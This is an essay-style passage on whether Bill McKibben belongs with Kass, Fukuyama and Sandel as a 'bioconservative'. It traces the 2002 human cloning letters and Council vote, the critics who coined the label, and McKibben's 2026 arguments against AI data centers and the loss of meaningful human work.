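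In *The End of Genetic Innocence*, a review of *Enough* for The Texas Observer, the historian James McWilliams complained that McKibben had avoided the link between technological change and the profit motive. McWilliams asked whether corporate America would forgo profit to do what was right, and thought the question deserved its own book. On this evidence, a Council appointed by George W. Bush was blunter about drug companies in 2003 than McKibben was about biotechnology companies, even though McKibben was the writer on the left.

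McKibben, like Kass, blamed individualism. He attacked "hyperindividualism" in *Enough*, and The Christian Century's reviewer found the same theme in his later book *Falter* (2019), where he connects climate change, gene editing and AI to individualism and the wish to escape death. But while Kass looks to inherited ideas of dignity for an alternative, McKibben looks to other people. He said in an interview with Heim (2019), *Why climate activist Bill McKibben is concerned about AI and genetic engineering*, that the answer "comes down to human solidarity".

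Bailey found this solidarity sinister. McKibben had asked readers to think of humanity as "one large individual organism", and Bailey replied in Reason that ideologies built on that metaphor had killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century. The comparison is unfair to McKibben, who wanted democratic politics to set the limits. Still, the metaphor is a poor one for a democrat because it leaves no room for disagreement.

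### Could a society stop?

McKibben used history to argue that societies can refuse a technology even after it becomes possible, which many people doubt. Between 1405 and 1430 the Chinese admiral Zheng He made at least seven voyages, reaching Arabia and Somalia with 300 huge ships and nearly 30,000 troops. China's emperors then burned the fleet and made it a capital offence to build a boat with more than two masts. Tokugawa Japan outlawed firearms for two centuries, in McKibben's account because the samurai thought guns were crude and any peasant could use one. The Amish reject tractors and home telephones, and by most standards they thrive.

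Bailey fairly objects that autocrats imposed the Chinese and Japanese decisions, while the Amish choose only for themselves. The samurai had good reason to ban a weapon that made a peasant their equal. None of McKibben's three examples shows a whole society freely giving up a technology, which is what he was asking for.

McKibben admitted that the examples were a stretch. According to The Texas Observer, he thought modern people had one advantage over the Chinese, the Japanese and the Amish, because the technologies he wanted modern people to refuse did not yet exist. This is a better argument than the historical one, because in 2003 no parent relied on germline engineering and no company depended on it for income. But the advantage doesn't last. In 2019 McKibben told the Los Angeles Times that a Chinese doctor had just produced the first two "designer babies", and that warning people about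 it felt like talking about climate change in 1989. Foreign rivals also make refusal difficult, as in Japan, which could do without modern guns only until American warships arrived in 1853.

### McKibben on AI in 2026

AI is harder to relinquish than designer babies were in 2003, because people already use it every day. McKibben worried about AI in *Falter*, where he writes that people must keep the "human game" going and also keep it human. Green House Think Tank's review of *Falter* illustrates these two aims with football, which needs a flat pitch but would also stop being football if the players came on with automatic weapons. The reviewer argues that people who handed most of their reasoning to machines and rewrote their genes would likewise no longer be playing a human game, even on a healthy planet.

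In *A human environmentalism*, published on 6 October 2026, McKibben begins with the practical dangers of AI. Data centers pollute air and water and use electricity that could replace fossil fuels. AI threatens jobs, and serious people, many of whom work or used to work at the leading AI companies, think it has a real chance of killing most or all of humanity. He thinks these are good enough reasons to "pull the plug on this technology, to the extent we still can".

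He then turns to meaning, arguing that people have been "defined by our limitations, and our struggles against them", so a technology that promises to remove those limits takes away much of what it is to be human. He deliberately picks a trivial example, the imitation New Yorker cartoons that chatbots had begun producing, which included the signatures of real cartoonists. Jason Adam Katzenstein, one of the magazine's cartoonists, saw this as an attack on labor by people who find cartoonists slow and expensive. McKibben agrees, but is more bothered that machines are taking over a small, delightful part of human life. He also says of writing letters that "The point is the doing", even though a program that keeps offering to write them for him would let him produce more.

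His more serious example is a letter in which leading mathematicians protested against the use of AI to solve their profession's central problems. They wrote that years of training once produced understanding and new questions as well as answers. When AI supplies the answers directly, people may not gain the understanding. This objection is more precise than McKibben's general claim about limits, because it is about a specific thing people can lose even when the answer is right.

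McKibben's left politics help his argument about meaning, because Katzenstein's complaint about wages shows why a personal refusal to use AI may not be enough to keep the work alive. The familiar reply is that nobody has to use the machine. People still play chess, though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s, and McKibben can go on writing his own letters. Bailey's point about the Amish would apply here too. But a cartoonist who refuses to use AI still has to sell drawings in competition with people who use it, and few people can spend years learning a craft that no longer pays.

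The practical dangers also help McKibben's case. His argument against enhancement lacked clear harm to bystanders, but a data center's neighbors can object to dirty air without agreeing on what makes life meaningful. Bostrom would let the state intervene when one person's freedom harms another, so even a transhumanist could accept some limits on these grounds. As in the climate case, the argument about meaning is again an additional reason for people who already have several others.

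Three weeks earlier, McKibben (2026) had made the political case in *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation*. AI executives had just expressed support for slowing down their research, and he wanted Democrats to take advantage of that. He describes a data center as a device for burning natural gas. He cites a BloombergNEF forecast that gas use for powering data centers will rise by 15 billion cubic feet a day in the decade to 2035, which is more than any country except China, Russia, Iran and the United States now consumes. When Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, proposed some limits on data centers, a gas producers' association said it was disappointed.

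McKibben now blames particular people, something McWilliams had found missing from *Enough*. He thinks the resistance to data centers spread partly because it gave people "a chance to stand up to the oligarchs". He praises Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium and drafts a campaign speech in which a candidate tells voters that some of the richest people on earth forced AI on them. The local campaigns also give him a better precedent than Ming China, because ordinary residents started them. They still fall far short of relinquishment, since a company that loses one site can look for another.

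### The other three and AI

Fukuyama has become more worried about AI, though for political reasons. In *Delegation and Destruction*, which RealClearBooks carried in 2025, he wrote that he had come to appreciate its real dangers better as he learned more, and mentioned faked videos, which undermine trust in institutions and deepen polarization. The summary of his podcast episode, *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, warns that people will delegate too much authority to machines. He also doubts the grander promises about AI. In *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*, Fukuyama (2025) mocked Silicon Valley's worship of very smart people and argued that AI can't build a new society by itself.

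In a 2026 interview, Aarhus University's *People that live in a democracy need to understand a little bit*, Fukuyama named inequality as the greatest fear. A few people might become fabulously rich while others lose their livelihoods, and countries at the forefront of AI might gain power over the rest. That is close to McKibben's own view. But Fukuyama then said people should "wait and observe", because AI might instead complement their existing work. McKibben has heard such advice about the climate for almost forty years, and he wants to act first. The two are closer on manual skill. In a 2026 conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Fukuyama discussed building things by hand as an antidote to dependence on big technology companies.

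In February 2026 the American Enterprise Institute announced a Council on AI Ethics, inspired by the President's Council on Bioethics. According to The New Atlantis' *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), Brian Boyd wrote the founding document, with contributions by Bill Drexel and Matt Elmore. Nancy Berlinger, in The Hastings Center's *Don’t Settle for Plastic Flowers*, says the document reflects Kass's interest in what it means to stay human. But Kass is not one of the council's nineteen members, and Berlinger's claim is about his influence, so it would be a mistake to quote the document as his view of AI.

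The influence is still easy to see. The council opposes "expressly transhuman or posthuman ideologies" and worries that people who hand their learning, memory and care for others to chatbots will lose the habits these require. Kass's question about the downloaded physics textbook raised much the same worry. The council's approach to policy also resembles that of Kass's Council. In *Off-Loading Ourselves*, Boyd wants people to ask who they are and who they hope to become before they ask what to do about AI. McKibben's subtitle in 2003 was *Staying Human in an Engineered Age*, and the subtitle of *Off-Loading Ourselves* is *An Inquiry into Staying Human in the Age of AI*. But McKibben is asking for a halt, while the council is asking for reflection.

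Sandel's argument from giftedness applies only partly to AI. It would apply to parents who used AI to manage every hour of a child's education, since that is the drive for mastery he criticized in 2004. His fear that people would stop seeing talent as luck applies less well. A program that draws better than a gifted cartoonist makes the cartoonist's talent worth less money, but it gives nobody a reason to think the talent was earned.

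## How the cloning fight and the critics made a group

Critics began to place McKibben among conservatives in 2002, a year before he published *Enough*, because he had signed a letter about cloning. He had earlier signed a letter against germline engineering that was clearly not conservative.

### What McKibben signed

In February 2000 scientists met at Asilomar in California, twenty-five years after a famous conference there on the risks of genetic research. Opponents of germline engineering, who wanted it banned, circulated an open letter to the participants, Center for Genetics and Society's *Say "No" To Germline Engineering* (2000). The signers complained that many advocates no longer pretended to want the technology only for therapy and spoke of enhancing the species. In a passage that appears in GMWatch's *important quotes on techno eugenics* (2000), they called this vision of the future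 "grotesque" and objected to scientists who declared it inevitable. According to the collection *What Others are Saying About Cloning and Inheritable Genetic Modification*, more than 150 "progressive and environmentalist leaders" signed, including McKibben, the energy analyst Amory Lovins and the poet Gary Snyder. So McKibben took his position alongside other environmentalists almost two years before Bush created the Council.

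The cloning debate brought conservatives into the group. In July 2001 the House of Representatives voted to ban all human cloning, including research cloning, and some supporters of abortion rights voted with opponents of abortion. Abate (2001) reported in *Odd-Couple Pairing in US Cloning Debate* that both camps saw human clones as the first step towards designer babies, but feminists feared a trade in women's eggs and wombs, while abortion opponents had religious objections. The following February, Weiss (2002), in *Cloning Creates Odd Bedfellows*, described environmental groups as standing "shoulder to shoulder" with religious and political conservatives.

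The Senate was then considering rival bills. Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican who opposed abortion, wanted to ban both kinds of cloning. The Democrats Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy wanted to ban only reproductive cloning. In January 2002 Jeremy Rifkin, a veteran campaigner against biotechnology, circulated a statement in favour of banning both, which The Nation published as *Statement in Support of Legislation to Prohibit Cloning*. The signers admitted that they might differ on reproductive issues, but they agreed that nobody should clone a human embryo as a "resource" for experiments. They also warned of a market in women's eggs, patents on embryos and commercial eugenics. They included Wendell Berry, Naomi Klein, Norman Mailer and Wesley J. Smith, a contributor to the conservative *Weekly Standard*. McKibben, Kass, Fukuyama and Sandel are not on the list.

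McKibben signed a milder letter, the Center for Genetics and Society's *Open Letter to US Senate on Human Cloning* (19 March 2002). The signers asked for a ban on reproductive cloning and a moratorium on research cloning. They argued that stem cell research did not yet need cloned embryos, and that if laboratories made them in large numbers, somebody would be more likely to bring one to birth. They called themselves strong supporters of reproductive rights and biomedical research, and did not claim in the letter that an embryo has a right to life.

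The Center for Genetics and Society's press release *As Vote Nears, 100 Liberal Leaders and Experts Tell U.S. Senate* (2002) presents the moratorium as a third alternative to the two parties' proposals. In it, the law professor Alexander Capron recalls that biologists halted the first recombinant DNA experiments, which joined genes from different organisms, until they could assess the risk. This is a much better precedent for the signers than Ming China or Tokugawa Japan, because specialists in a free country chose to stop. But their halt was temporary, while McKibben wanted people to give up germline engineering permanently.

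Kass did not sign the letter. Richard Hayes, the center's director, told The American Prospect that the organizers had left out both Kass and Rifkin because the two men supported a ban on research cloning, not just a moratorium. Chris Mooney, who had asked him about it, thought Hayes was also trying to keep the group apart from conservative opponents of abortion.

### "Unlikely Allies Against Cloning"

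McKibben worried less about his allies. Soon after the letter appeared, he defended it in a New York Times op-ed, "Unlikely Allies Against Cloning", which The American Prospect quotes. He described the signers as a "broad coalition of environmentalists, feminists and other progressives", and admitted that their position was "arguably closer to the stance of most conservative Republicans". He did not think this discredited the position, writing that "the surge of new technology makes new issues — and new alliances — possible."

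McKibben opposed research cloning because, he said, "cloning of any kind is a step toward genetic engineering" and toward "leaving the natural world behind". He worried about liberalism's faith in scientific progress. He also expected trouble from ideological "border guards" on both sides. People on the left would tell environmentalists to go back to fighting climate change, and libertarians would criticize the conservatives who had joined him just as harshly.

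McKibben was right about how close the positions were, since a moratorium has the same effect as a ban while it lasts, but the reasons behind them differed more. An abortion opponent like Brownback objects to research cloning because it destroys an embryo, and would object even if it led to nothing else. McKibben objected because of what it might lead to. A law that reliably kept cloned embryos in the laboratory and prevented anyone from engineering children would have met most of his objections but none of Brownback's.

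The op-ed is also hard to reconcile with McKibben's later remark to Salon that he was not trying to build alliances with social conservatives. He had used the word "alliances" himself in 2002, though perhaps he distinguished between voting the same way and campaigning together.

### How the Council voted

The President's Council on Bioethics published its cloning report in July 2002. All the members thought reproductive cloning unethical and wanted Congress to ban it. They split over research cloning, and the report names the members on each side. Ten of them, including Kass and Fukuyama, recommended a four-year moratorium. Seven, including Sandel, recommended letting the research go ahead under strict federal regulation. (The law professor Stephen Carter was a member too, but his name is on neither list.)

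Four months after McKibben signed the letter to the Senate, Kass and Fukuyama recommended almost exactly the policy it proposed. Both documents combined a permanent ban on reproductive cloning with a pause on research cloning, partly to give the public time to argue and regulators time to prepare. This agreement is the best evidence for treating the three men as a group, and it also puts Sandel on the other side.

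The ten members of the majority had different reasons for their vote. Some thought research cloning could never be ethical and wanted time to persuade the country. Others wanted time to write regulations under which it might proceed. The ethicist Gilbert Meilaender wrote, in a personal statement that the President's Council on Bioethics printed with the report, that he would have preferred a permanent ban and accepted a four-year moratorium as the best he could get. Neither Kass nor Fukuyama submitted a statement, so their votes alone don't show which of these reasons they had. Hayes had counted Kass among those who wanted a ban.

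Sandel wrote a statement that starts from the idea of giftedness he later used against enhancement. He considered whether an embryo is a thing, a person, or something in between. If it were a person, he argued, taking stem cells from it would be like taking organs from a baby, and the ten-year prison term in recent anti-cloning legislation would be absurdly light. He also noted that at least half of all embryos in natural pregnancies are lost, and that people do not hold funerals for them. But he thought treating an embryo as a mere thing misses its importance as the beginning of a human life. He therefore took the middle position and compared the embryo to an ancient sequoia. Carving initials in the tree fails to respect it, even though it is not a person, but a weighty enough purpose can justify cutting it down.

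Sandel thought curing disease was such a purpose. He called cloning to create designer babies "the ultimate expression of the hubris" that comes from losing reverence for life as a gift, but he called stem cell research "a noble exercise of our human ingenuity". William F. May, from whom Sandel took the phrase "openness to the unbidden", voted with him.

McKibben could have used Sandel's sequoia example himself, but the two drew opposite conclusions about cloned embryos because they disagreed about where the research would lead. Sandel thought people were "right to worry" about embryo farms and a trade in eggs, but he didn't accept that research cloning must lead to them. He wanted the government to license the research and restrict the sale of eggs and sperm. McKibben thought cloning for research was already a step towards engineering children. Fewer than half of the Council's members shared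 Sandel's confidence in regulation. Neither side could prove its forecast in 2002, because research cloning had not got beyond the earliest experiments.

### Attacks from the left, welcomes from the right

Mooney thought McKibben and his fellow signers were helping abortion opponents. In The American Prospect's *Sins of Petition*, he reported that Brownback had boasted on television of his support from environmental groups and had repeated their worry about "the commodification of the human species". In an earlier column for the magazine, Mooney wrote that Brownback hardly bothered with a pro-life argument, "he was so busy making liberal anti-corporate ones." The National Right to Life Committee also cited environmental and women's health organizations in advertisements aimed at two Democratic senators.

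Mooney also showed that the left-wing coalition was smaller than it looked. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth had joined, but the Sierra Club, the Natural Resources Defense Council and Planned Parenthood had not. A press secretary at the Union of Concerned Scientists told The American Prospect that the cloning opponents were "the whole tamper-with-nature crowd" and that his organization left philosophical questions to others. Evidently, few professional environmentalists shared McKibben's argument about the meaning of nature.

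Some signers backed out. The historian Howard Zinn, who had signed Rifkin's statement, asked Mooney to explain the difference between stem cells and cloned embryos, and then said he regretted signing. The political theorist Michael Walzer withdrew from the letter that McKibben signed after deciding that it "seemed to bring us too close to Senator Brownback's position". Mooney also objected, with good reason, that the letter gave no end date for the moratorium, which made it hard to tell from a ban. The Council's majority avoided this problem by proposing a moratorium that would lapse after four years if Congress did nothing.

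Ronald Bailey attacked the same alliance from the libertarian side. Early in 2003, after the Raelians, a religious sect, claimed to have cloned a baby, McKibben wrote another op-ed against cloning. Bailey replied in Reason's *Bill McKibben's Incoherence on Genetic Science* that McKibben and other "political ecologists" were joining Kass and Bill Kristol, the editor of *The Weekly Standard*, in "a growing Neo-Luddite movement". He said the movement wanted to "stand athwart history, yelling stop", William F. Buckley's motto for conservatism. "Neo-Luddite" is a poor description of Kass, who had done research in molecular biology and whose moratorium did not cover other stem cell research.

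The right welcomed the alliance with fewer reservations. In *Strange Clonefellows*, a Washington Examiner article about Rifkin's statement, Wesley Smith hoped that the fight against cloning would be a battle "not of left versus right but of right versus wrong". He described the signers as leftists, although the list in The Nation includes his own name. Mooney thought Brownback had borrowed his arguments about commerce from the left. Smith claimed that conservatives had long made the same points and that reporters obsessed with abortion had ignored them. Rifkin told Smith that he was "very uncomfortable" working with people whose other views he rejected.

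Smith's article does not mention McKibben. Russell Moore, an evangelical writer, discovered McKibben later, through *Enough*. In *Enough Is Not Enough*, he wrote that it was hard to imagine someone he had less in common with, since McKibben was an environmentalist who had written a book in favour of smaller families. Yet he found himself "saying 'Amen' an awful lot". He liked McKibben's account of loneliness and the fear of death, and compared the book to Ecclesiastes because it exposed the vanity of a self-made life without offering ultimate hope.

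Moore also cited McKibben in support of positions that McKibben may not have held. *Enough* quotes enthusiasts who want cyborgs to escape the distinction between men and women. Moore took this to support his own view that the sexual revolution was a flight from the Creator, though he conceded that McKibben might not recognize the relevant chapter of the Bible "on a printed page".

In a 2004 *Harper's* essay, Gary Greenberg gave a better reason for the grouping than the cloning votes had. He read *Enough* beside *Beyond Therapy* and Kass's book, and found McKibben on a path "remarkably similar" to the Council's. He thought Kass and McKibben both belonged to a tradition, running through Hawthorne and the philosopher Martin Heidegger, that criticizes technology not only for its effects but also as a way of living, or in Kass's words, "an entire way of being in the world". On this reading, the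 two men share a criticism of modern life, and cloning is only one example of what they object to.

Greenberg thought they disagreed about politics. In *Enough*, McKibben welcomes the "weird coalitions" that form when people say "enough", and Greenberg's examples include McKibben and Fukuyama. McKibben expected a new politics to form around the enough point. Greenberg thought the Council failed to see that kind of political change. He also saw in Kass a neoconservative suspicion of free individuals who use extraordinary means to change their station in life. That suspicion would be strange in McKibben, who objected that engineering would take away people's freedom to choose their own lives.

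### The name and the lists

It is not clear who first called these writers bioconservatives, but the word was in use by December 2004. That month, Dale Carrico offered a provisional definition in *The Trouble with "Transhumanism"*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a research group sympathetic to enhancement. He defined bioconservatism as hesitancy about technological development in general and strong opposition to genetic, prosthetic or cognitive modification of human beings. It could come from religious and cultural conservatism on the right or from environmentalism on the left, so the definition could include McKibben.

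In his 2005 paper on posthuman dignity, Bostrom named six prominent bioconservatives: Kass, Fukuyama, the health lawyer George Annas, Smith, Rifkin and McKibben. All six had taken a public position on cloning in 2002. Kass and Fukuyama voted for the Council's moratorium, Annas and McKibben signed the letter to the Senate, and Smith and Rifkin signed the statement for a complete ban. Bostrom does not say he chose them for this reason, and all six had written against some use of biotechnology. Still, the list closely matches the coalition that newspapers had been describing. It leaves out Sandel, who had voted against the moratorium, even though his essay against enhancement had been in print for a year.

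Agar (2007), in *Whereto Transhumanism?*, gave a shorter list, again without Sandel: Kass, Fukuyama, McKibben and Rifkin. He wrote that intellectual movements often get their unity from "a shared sense of who the enemy is", and that transhumanists called their enemies "bioconservatives" or "bio-Luddites".

Sandel had joined the group by 2009. That year, in *Bioconservatism, Bioliberalism, and the Wisdom of Reflecting on Repugnance*, Roache and Clarke treated him and Kass together. They complained that bioconservatives were unclear about why enhancement is objectionable, and quoted both men on the difficulty of putting their unease into words. By then Sandel's essay had become a book, and philosophers were arguing more about enhancement than about cloned embryos, so his vote for research cloning no longer mattered much. In *Enhancing Conservatism*, Roache and Savulescu (2016) likewise name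 Kass, Sandel and Fukuyama.

The transhumanist James Hughes paid more attention to the differences between left and right. Hughes (2006) described the bioconservatives as "an incredibly diverse coalition", with the religious right as its "backbone and anchor". He placed McKibben among its "extreme ecologists and romantic Luddites". Hughes also wrote about "left bioconservatives". He thought that independent regulation and universal health care could address their worries about safety and fair access, but not a deeper hostility to the Enlightenment. McKibben doesn't fit either category well. Free genetic enhancement for everyone would not satisfy him, yet he defended democracy and individual choice, which are Enlightenment values.

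### How well the label fits

Whether the four writers belong together depends on how a critic defines bioconservatism. Carrico defined it as a general hesitancy about technology, which fits McKibben and probably Kass, but hardly fits Sandel, who called stem cell research noble. Bostrom's definition was broader, and all four fit it because they opposed using technology to modify human nature. But he added that bioconservatives often want global bans on enhancement. McKibben wanted people everywhere to give up germline engineering. Sandel never asked for a ban on enhancement, and Kass, who voted to halt research cloning, thought enhancement too remote for political action.

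*Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, an essay on Bostrom's website, defines bioconservatives more narrowly, as people who accept therapy but reject enhancement. Sandel, who joined the group late, fits this definition best of the four. McKibben fits less neatly because he rejects germline engineering even as a cure, as does Kass because his Council had declined to rest its case on the distinction between therapy and enhancement.

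The critics admitted that they were simplifying. Bostrom wrote that any brief description of the two camps skips "significant nuances", and noted that Kass's unease seemed religious in origin while Fukuyama's was secular. Agar acknowledged differences among the people on his list, but said they all wanted to keep people human, even if that meant keeping them "dumb, diseased, and short-lived". That is unfair to McKibben, who accepted gene therapy for the sick. In a review of a book by the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno, Reason (2012) called the bioconservative alliance "uneasy", a better description than the earlier "Neo-Luddite movement".

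None of the four appears to have adopted the label "bioconservative". It suits Kass's respect for inherited ideas of dignity, but it is misleading about Sandel's politics and more so about McKibben's. McKibben said in The New York Times that he and conservative Republicans were close on cloning, but he still called his own side progressives.
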